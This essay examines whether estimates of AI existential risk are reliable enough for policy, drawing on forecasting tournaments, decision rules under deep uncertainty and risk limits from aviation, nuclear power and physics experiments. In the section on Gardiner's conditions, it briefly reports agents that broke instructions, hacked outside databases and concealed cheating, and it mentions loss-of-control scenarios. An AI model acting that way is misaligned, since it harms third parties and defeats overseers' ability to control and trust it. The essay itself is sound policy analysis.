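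In September 2026 they republished the essay, with a short preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to how policymakers receive the numbers. Almost every other forecast that reaches a government comes from a validated method, and they want officials to notice that forecasts of AI existential risk don't. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and Narayanan advises a forecasting project at the Forecasting Research Institute.

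### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best attempt to get reliable estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

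| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The estimate of an expert at the upper quartile is at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the lower quartile. The institute reported that few participants changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to general views of the world that had little to do with AI. The evidence they share can't be very strong if months of argument among well-informed people left a gap that wide.

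If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have often outperformed subject experts. The tournament's short-term questions give little support for that choice. When the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached it that July. The institute found no connection between accuracy on such questions and a participant's estimate of the long-term danger, so the results don't support the experts' 3 percent either.

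The wording of a question can affect the estimate more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for the probability of extinction from AI as a percentage, the median answer was about 2 percent. When it asked for odds and listed some rare events for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, the median fell to around 1 in 30 million. Most people probably had no particular number in mind and picked one that looked small on the scale in front of them, such as 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 100. A public poll that reports 2 percent is therefore very weak evidence that people believe the risk is 2 percent.

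Experts work with numbers more often, but they have the same trouble expressing a vague belief as an exact figure. Hinton has joked about this by putting the probability at 11.73 percent. According to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, which reports on a talk he gave in Vienna, his usual 10 to 20 percent means that extinction is a possibility to take seriously and that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing. Listeners don't always understand such figures that way. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent.

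Philip Tetlock, who helped organize the tournament, is now involved in a project that asks AI systems for forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. The systems may be repeating what people have written, as Kauk suspected of the chatbots he questioned. The project's forecasts of smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a loss of a billion pounds, are more promising because some of those disasters may happen within a few years, and outsiders can then compare the forecasts with events.

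### Choosing without a number

The Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. They fund several approaches at once, prefer measures that are cheap and reversible, and adjust their plans as evidence comes in.

Deciding whether the preparations are worth the money still implies a probability. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy, or about $4.5 trillion. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year, or about $8 to $16 billion worldwide. If preparation prevented the entire loss, it would pay for itself at a yearly probability of 0.2 to 0.4 percent, even with no value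 placed on the lives. If it prevented a tenth of the loss, the break-even point would be 2 to 4 percent. A finance minister who refuses the money is acting as if the probability were below the break-even point.

In a discussion on Marcus's newsletter, a researcher who works on AI risk models recommends finding the decision thresholds first, since p(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions. A forecaster then only has to say which side of the threshold the probability is on, and a wide range may be enough for that.

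Suppose the evidence narrows the probability of catastrophe only to between 0.1 and 20 percent. With 8 billion lives at risk, the break-even probability depends on what the system would do if it worked.

| If the system works | Break-even probability | What the range of 0.1 to 20% implies |
|---|---|---|
| It saves 1 million lives | about 0.01% | don't build it |
| It saves 81 million lives | about 1% | undecided |
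| It adds 1,360 years to every life, as Bostrom assumes | about 97% | build it |

In two of the three cases, the choice between building the system and never building it is clear, even though the highest estimate is 200 times the lowest. Only the middle case needs a better estimate, and that estimate only has to show whether the risk is above or below 1 percent.

A range of probabilities can also justify safety measures. If the low end of the range is a 0.1 percent risk of death, halving that risk is worth $5,000 per person at the $10 million per life that American agencies use. Any measure that halves the risk for less than $5,000 per person is therefore worth buying at every probability in the range.

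Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it, and that a good policy should also have to work if the risk is high. That seems right. The essay still makes a strong case against quoting p(doom) in a law, but its case against the law itself is much weaker.

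Another reader raised a problem that giving a range doesn't solve, which is that AI risk has no baseline without prevention. Analysts can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. They can't do the same for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of building a product people want to use. A decision therefore requires the probability of catastrophe under a particular option, such as launching now or launching after two more years of tests, and few published estimates are conditional in this way.

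In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus defends numbers on other grounds. The employee argues that numbers let others track who has been right about AI progress, and that people can use them alongside scenarios and descriptions. Harford's example of a mainframe maker shows why people would need scenarios and descriptions as well. The company had careful forecasts of the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought about whether customers would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

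### Rules for deep uncertainty

When the range doesn't determine the best choice, decision theorists offer several rules, which are easiest to compare on one example. A company can proceed with a powerful system now, delay it for two years of tests and then launch it with restrictions, or stop for good. The restrictions limit the damage if the system is dangerous. The values below are invented, with zero for a world that never gets the system.

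| Option | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Average at a 0.1% risk | Average at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 98.9 | −120 |
| Delay | 90 | −200 | 89.7 | 32 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One approach replaces the single probability with every value the evidence allows, here 0.1 to 20 percent, and rejects any option that isn't best for at least one of them. Proceeding is best below about 1.2 percent and delaying is best above that, so the company should reject stopping. Isaac Levi would choose between the other two by comparing their worst outcomes, which are −200 for delaying and −1,000 for proceeding, so he would delay.

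A set of probabilities describes some people's beliefs better than a single number does. Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10Years?* Someone who accepts every value from 2 to 20 percent could consistently say both. For such a person, delay is the only acceptable option. The weakness of this approach is that the ends of the range are guesses too. If the upper end were 35 percent instead of 20, stopping would be acceptable again as well.

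Maximin, the most cautious of the rules, is to pick the option with the best worst outcome, regardless of probabilities. Here it favors stopping, because zero is better than −200 or −1,000. It would still favor stopping if success gained a million points and failure lost only one. The economist John Harsanyi made fun of this rule with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a good one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so a follower of maximin stays in New York.

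In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a milder version, which applies maximin to a set of probabilities and so takes the danger seriously without treating it as certain. The company works out each option's average at the probability that is worst for that option, then picks the option with the highest average. The worst probability for both proceeding and delaying is 20 percent, while stopping is worth zero at every probability. Delaying has the highest average, at 32.

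The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighting each option's best and worst outcomes according to how optimistic the decision maker is. With equal weights, proceeding scores −450, delaying −55 and stopping 0. With 80 percent of the weight on the best outcome, the scores are −120, 32 and 0, the same as the averages in the last column. When only two things can happen, giving the worse one a weight of 20 percent gives the same scores as assuming a 20 percent risk. Hurwicz's rule therefore still requires a guess, but the number is described as an attitude instead of a belief.

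Others would average the whole range into one probability. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, but he prefers to say that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The average is about 2.1 percent, which matches neither possibility but is still the right number to use for a decision that has to be made today. The spread matters if research could find out which risk is the real one, because the company could then proceed if it is 0.1 percent and hold back if it is 20 percent.

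### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties often handle deep uncertainty with a precautionary principle instead of a formula. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

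This is a weak form of the principle. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open what to do, and "cost-effective" means that someone still has to compare costs with benefits. Under it, an official couldn't delay action on AI just because researchers disagree about the probability. But it doesn't help the official decide how much to spend in the meantime, or whether a pause would be cost-effective.

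Strong forms of the precautionary principle go further and require people to hold back from an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, wanted the burden of proof to fall on the proponents and not on the public. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants to restrict the activity. When hardly any evidence is available, the side with the burden loses, so the choice of who bears it can decide the question before anyone has looked at AI.

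Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, like Cheney's doctrine, can forbid every option. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal, a ban on genetically modified crops may leave people hungry, and nobody can prove that either ban is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They tend to notice the dangers of new technologies more than the harm from going without them, which is spread out and familiar. Sunstein still accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, as long as people also consider the dangers of the precaution.

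In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when worst-case reasoning is sound. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice: the decision makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes invented threats like the one in Pascal's mugging. The conditions don't hold for Harsanyi's traveler, because crash rates are well known and a good job is worth a lot to him.

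### Whether advanced AI meets Gardiner's conditions

The critics of p(doom) give the best reason to think AI meets maximin's condition about probabilities. If they are right that no past cases, theory or track record can support an estimate, then maximin is meant for subjects like AI. Someone who thinks the evidence supports a range of 0.1 to 20 percent has to disagree, at least in part. A range that wide is not very informative, but it is enough to rule out some options, and maximin ignores it.

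People also disagree about whether the feared outcome is realistic. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it is. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of labeling some risks speculative and giving them low priority. The July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, is some evidence for the project's view. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of environmental alarm, accepts those facts but finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. The two critics have found that new risks usually resemble old ones once someone examines the path to disaster step by step. The attack makes a loss of control over some systems realistic. It is much weaker evidence for extinction, which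 would take many further steps, though Gardiner's condition requires only a credible threat, not a probable one.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but maximin is only useful if the cautious option has a better worst case. For a single company or country it may not, because a rival could build the same system with less care and cause the same extinction. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer either stopping or going ahead. Drastic measures can also do harm. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Kapoor and Narayanan compare a ban on spreading dangerous AI with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military force, although it was helped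 by the fact that a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equally hard bottleneck, and they expect rival states to match the leading systems within months. A worldwide stop that everyone obeyed would have a much better worst case than a unilateral one, but nobody has shown how to achieve it.

The condition about gains is the hardest for a permanent stop to meet. If AI might cure patients with incurable diseases and enrich people in extreme poverty, these people care a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to them. People in rich countries might say that they already live well enough. Jones's model gives them some support, since under some of his assumptions well-being is already close to its ceiling.

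A short delay for testing meets that condition more easily than a permanent ban, because it gives up only a year or two of the benefits, though that loss would still matter to anyone who died during the delay. Even the critics object to it less. Kapoor and Narayanan think a measure needs stronger justification the more it relies on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who wouldn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

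## How much risk of disaster is accepted, and who has to agree

Governments have set numerical limits on how likely a fatal accident can be for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants before they stop the activity. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe can be compared with these risks that societies already accept, but only if the units match, because 1 percent per flight, 1 percent per year and a one-time 1 percent chance are very different risks.

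### Limits in force

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls an aircraft failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. Under its guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such failure should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

That figure is for only one of the many ways an airliner can fail. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces it to an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of a plane's systems together. Engineers divided this among an assumed 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident. At the overall objective, a ten-hour flight has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident. A plane would have to fly for about 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years without landing, to reach a 1 percent chance. Price counts roughly 100,000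 commercial flights a day. If each had a 1 percent chance of crashing, there would be about 1,000 crashes a day.

The FAA doesn't accept a low calculated probability by itself. The one-in-a-billion figure is guidance, and the underlying regulation also forbids designs in which a single failure causes a catastrophe. Manufacturers must justify their assumptions and data as well, because the FAA considers purely numerical analysis too uncertain.

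The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal that the chance of damage to a reactor's core be no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The United States has about 94 commercial reactors, so if each only just met the goal, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be almost 1 percent a year. Core damage need not be a disaster for the public. When part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. In the 1990s the commission's advisers wanted to make the core damage figure a fundamental safety goal, but the commission rejected the idea, according to an NRC meeting transcript.

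Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from the risk to each person. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, HSE considers the risk broadly acceptable. Between those levels, companies have to reduce the risk until further precautions would cost far more than they are worth. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

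*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American regulators once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each at 30 in a million. Regulators replaced these with one combined limit about equal to their sum. The narrower the danger a limit covers, the stricter it has to be to keep the total risk the same.

| What the figure covers | Figure | Unit |
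|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure of an aircraft system, US | 1 in 1 billion | flight hour |
| All such failures in one aircraft | 1 in 10 million | flight hour |
| Damage to a reactor core, US | 1 in 10,000 | reactor-year |
| Expected casualties among the public from a rocket, US | 0.0001 | launch |
| Death of a member of the public, UK | 1 in 10,000 | person per year |

If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in a single year, each person's risk that year would be 100 times the British limit for the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the same 1 percent would be ten times the limit each year, and over a century it would equal the limit. But meeting the limit for each person doesn't make a danger to everyone acceptable. For 8 billion people, a risk at the limit means 800,000 expected deaths a year. HSE notes that a low average risk to individuals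 can add up to a total that society won't accept.

### Why limits tighten as possible deaths increase

HSE therefore has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from the chemical and fuel installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

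The simplest reason to tighten a limit for larger accidents is to keep the expected number of deaths the same. A 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths gives an expected 0.01 deaths a year. For an accident that kills 8 billion people, keeping that figure the same would require a probability of about 1 in 800 billion per year. A 1 percent risk of extinction spread over a century would be 80 million times that limit. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so this calculation shows only what proportional scaling would imply.

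Some regulators tighten their limits faster than that. A Dutch criterion for industrial sites lowered the allowed probability of an accident a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. One disaster with 1,000 deaths can destroy a town and overwhelm its hospitals, which 1,000 separate accidents around the country would not do. If an AI system caused human extinction, there would also be nobody left to learn from the failure, whereas after a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and engineers change the next plane.

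Regulators don't agree on how strict to be. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for certain installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, and someone could choose either as a precedent for AI. Even the British limit is far below 1 percent, and it is for an accident that kills only 1,000 people.

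HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that would forbid anything with a conceivable link to extinction, so a regulator would still need to set a maximum acceptable probability.

### The first atomic bomb test

The scientists who tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 had no such limit. Some had asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei, which make up most of the air, fuse and release more heat. If fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Their calculations indicated that this wouldn't happen, and the test went ahead.

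Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a chain reaction in nitrogen, and that reactions in steam from the oceans were less dangerous still. But they admitted a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They called further work highly desirable, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They did not estimate the probability of disaster. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds their arguments convincing.

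In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. By her account, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent doesn't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

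Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he did give the figure. The figure would then show how much risk Compton thought acceptable rather than how much there was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. More people than that died on an average day of the war, and someone who believed the bomb would shorten it might have defended taking that risk. But a small group in a secret project decided for everyone, including people in neutral countries. Kent notes that the figure caused no apparent controversy when it became public 14 years later.

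### The space shuttle

NASA had a target for the risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle, but its own people disagreed about whether the shuttle met it. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA managers told the commission investigating the accident that they aimed to keep the chance of catastrophic failure to 1 in 100,000. According to Price, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that the engineers he asked put the risk at about 1 in 100.

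Both figures are per launch, so we can check them against the shuttle's record. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle launch. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one loss by then was about 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it was about 22 percent. The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA also lost *Columbia* in 2003. Two losses in 135 launches are about 260,000 times as likely at the engineers' figure as at the managers'.

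Engineers had identified a specific danger before *Challenger* launched, so the decision to launch didn't depend on either estimate. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues worked for Thiokol, which supplied the rubber O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months earlier, they had warned managers that the seals could fail and kill people. The forecast for the launch was below freezing, which made a failure more likely, and the engineers argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected. One asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

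A strict limit does little good if the people who want to launch also decide whether the vehicle meets it. With a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, the shuttle was already so dangerous that a warning from the people who knew the seals best should have been enough to stop the launch. Someone who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 might have seen the cold seals as a small exception to an excellent record.

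### What a particle collider should have to prove

The physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider in 1999 had no official risk limit to meet, and Kent asked what that limit should have been. He recommends treating an upper bound on the risk as if it were the real risk. If people wouldn't proceed at a risk that high, the bound alone doesn't justify proceeding.

Dar and colleagues put their main upper bound on the collider's risk at 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years. With 6 billion people alive at the time, that meant up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks the government would never have authorized the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, for instance through radiation. The laboratory's reviewers, using their most pessimistic assumptions, reached a bound of 1 in 100,000, or up to 60,000 expected deaths. Alvaro De Rújula, a coauthor of Dar's who led a safety panel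 at CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

De Rújula could point out that a bound isn't an estimate and the true risk may well be zero. Kent agrees, but says that someone who offers only a bound as reassurance has to defend the worst case it allows. He also assumes that people are averse to risk, so a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. Without this assumption, the comparison with 120 certain deaths is weaker, though the expected loss stays the same.

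Kent turns the argument into a limit by borrowing from British policy on nuclear waste. The radiation protection board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million per year. Accidents of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people. If the most anyone should accept is a 1 in a million chance per year of killing about five people, then a disaster that would kill 6 billion must have a probability of at most about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year to keep the same expected number of deaths. Kent then adds future generations. If the Earth lasts another billion years, as he assumes, and 10 billion people are alive at a time, each for 100 years, about 10¹⁷ people could still live, and the limit falls to 1 in 10²² per year. A 1 percent yearly risk is 10 trillion times the first limit, which counts only people now alive.

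Critics told Kent that he had left out the benefits of running a collider. He partly accepts this, since a collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But a laboratory that uses the benefits to justify the experiment has to admit that it is asking people to take a risk, and can no longer call the risk negligible.

Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to end humanity than an asteroid is. An asteroid has about a 1 in a billion chance of doing so each year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent couldn't justify those deaths by saying that far more die of natural causes. His reply seems right, especially because people might one day be able to deflect an asteroid.

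Kent's limits are hard to use, because no safety argument is reliable enough to show that a risk is as low as 1 in 10¹⁵. A regulator who applied them strictly could forbid any experiment for which someone had proposed a specific mechanism of disaster. Kent answers that careful preparation, such as more theoretical work and cautious trial experiments, could have lowered the Brookhaven bounds a good deal. His suggestions about procedure are easier to adopt. He wants society to agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and to involve experts who have no stake in the outcome.

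In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls that in 2000 his colleagues resisted the idea of weighing a risk by its impact as well as its probability. He thinks CERN's old reassurances would meet much stronger resistance today. He also warns against acting on a large expected loss before checking how well anyone can estimate it and whether other dangers are just as serious.

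### The case for numerical limits on AI

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also want organizations to decide how much risk is acceptable before they estimate the risk of a particular project. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that raises the yearly chance of a terrorist biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things.

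A model's capabilities are easier to test than its risks, but they are only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The same model is more dangerous if many people want to misuse it or if society has few defenses. Setting a threshold in terms of harm also lets a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. A company that commits to a number before testing can't decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

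As an invented example, suppose 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is then about 0.1 percent. Under the limit of 0.01 percentage points, a model may raise each group's chance by no more than a tenth. The company then has to work out which test results would indicate that much help and use them as its capability threshold.

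Every number in that example would be hard to find, partly because, as Koessler and colleagues note, companies and governments each hold only some of the relevant information. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues mention one safeguard, which is to have separate assessors judge separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. This makes it harder for anyone to aim for a convenient total, but it can also make the total too low through the multiple-stage fallacy.

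The limit also needs a baseline, so that a company knows what risk its model is adding to. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts only the danger beyond what its competitors' models already create or soon will, all of them might act recklessly because they expect the others to. For these reasons, the researchers recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

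In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had worked with Bostrom on collider risks, urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligent system would escape human control. He hoped that if several companies agreed on the figure, this would create the political will for international safety rules.

### What developers and the EU require

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still mostly used capability thresholds and did not all compare their models with the same baseline.

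These thresholds are open to interpretation. OpenAI defines a "High" capability as one that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" one as a "meaningful risk" of a qualitatively new threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework zero on whether it states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, on the same grounds. The phrase refers to a real danger, but a regulator can't enforce it consistently without numbers.

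The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also lets companies decide how much risk to accept, and it sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Companies that sign it have to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, explain how they judge whether the risk is acceptable, and hold back a model if it isn't. They must base the tiers on a model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk.

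In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. This is a strict standard for triggering precautions, because the company acts before it has proof. It is much less useful for judging how dangerous the model is. By Cromwell's rule nobody can completely rule out a claim about the world, so the phrase fits a probability of 0.1 percent as well as one of 60 percent. OpenAI later classified Astra as Critical and released it, but reserved its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Anthropic has described risks from its models as "low", which is no easier to interpret, because a 1 percent chance is low for rain but extremely high for a plane crash.

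No major developer or government appears to have adopted a maximum probability of AI catastrophe since Koessler and colleagues argued for one. The numbers in company frameworks usually measure performance on tests. A test score can show that a model has become more capable, but the company still has to decide how much danger it may impose on other people.

### Voluntary and imposed risk

In an influential 1969 paper in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks people accept. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities people choose, such as hunting and skiing, and for dangers they have little control over, such as those of electric power. He compared these risks with the benefits. For about the same benefit, people seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk when it was voluntary. By that ratio, someone who would take a 1 percent risk for a personal goal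 would accept only a 1 in 100,000 risk that others imposed for a similar benefit.

Starr inferred what people accept from the risks they were living with, but many may not have known the risks or had any way to avoid them. When Fischhoff and his colleagues from the overconfidence experiments asked people directly in 1978, people said many existing risks were too high. HSE's limits allow workers ten times as much risk as the public, a much smaller difference than Starr's factor of 1,000. His factor is therefore doubtful, although regulators and the public do treat chosen risks more leniently.

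An ordinary expected-loss calculation can justify endangering one person because someone else gains more. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from a right not to have others expose you to risk. He doesn't treat this right as absolute, since that would forbid driving, which endangers pedestrians. He allows people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic can pass this test because most people endanger others and also benefit from the roads.

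A 1 percent risk of catastrophe from AI would be harder to justify. A farmer in a poor country would share the danger with no guarantee of sharing the benefits, and a large average benefit wouldn't answer Hansson's objection. The company building the AI would have to show that the farmer also stands to gain enough to make the risk worthwhile, and that the arrangement is fair.

### Boarding a plane that may crash

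In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin compared AI to a plane and asked readers whether they would board it if half of the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Few people would, and even a 1 percent chance would be 10,000 times the aviation objective for a ten-hour flight. The comparison is useful because it turns an abstract percentage into a risk people already know how to judge, and because the warning comes from the engineers who built the plane.

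A worried passenger can stay at home, but nobody can decline to live in a world with superintelligent AI. The company is more like a pilot who takes off with everyone already on board, so the analogy is too favorable to the people building AI in this respect.

The passenger comparison also treats the benefits as private. A passenger who refuses to board gives up only their own trip, but someone who could stop AI would also be deciding for patients it might cure. If everyone had to agree, one person out of 8 billion could block a vaccine or a power station as easily as a dangerous experiment. The rule for a technology with shared benefits should therefore require less than unanimous consent, but much more than the consent of the people who build it.

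Public institutions usually settle such disagreements. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and mention public consultation as one way to involve the people at risk. HSE expects people with different values to negotiate its limits. But a national regulator answers only to its own country. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if it alone decided to allow a 1 percent risk of extinction, about 96 percent of the people exposed would have had no vote.

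Future generations have no say in these risks either, but a regulator can still protect them. The British radiation board told operators to protect people in the future at least as well as people alive now. For an extinction risk, equal protection would mean counting the loss of future people's whole lives, as Kent did to reach his stricter limit.
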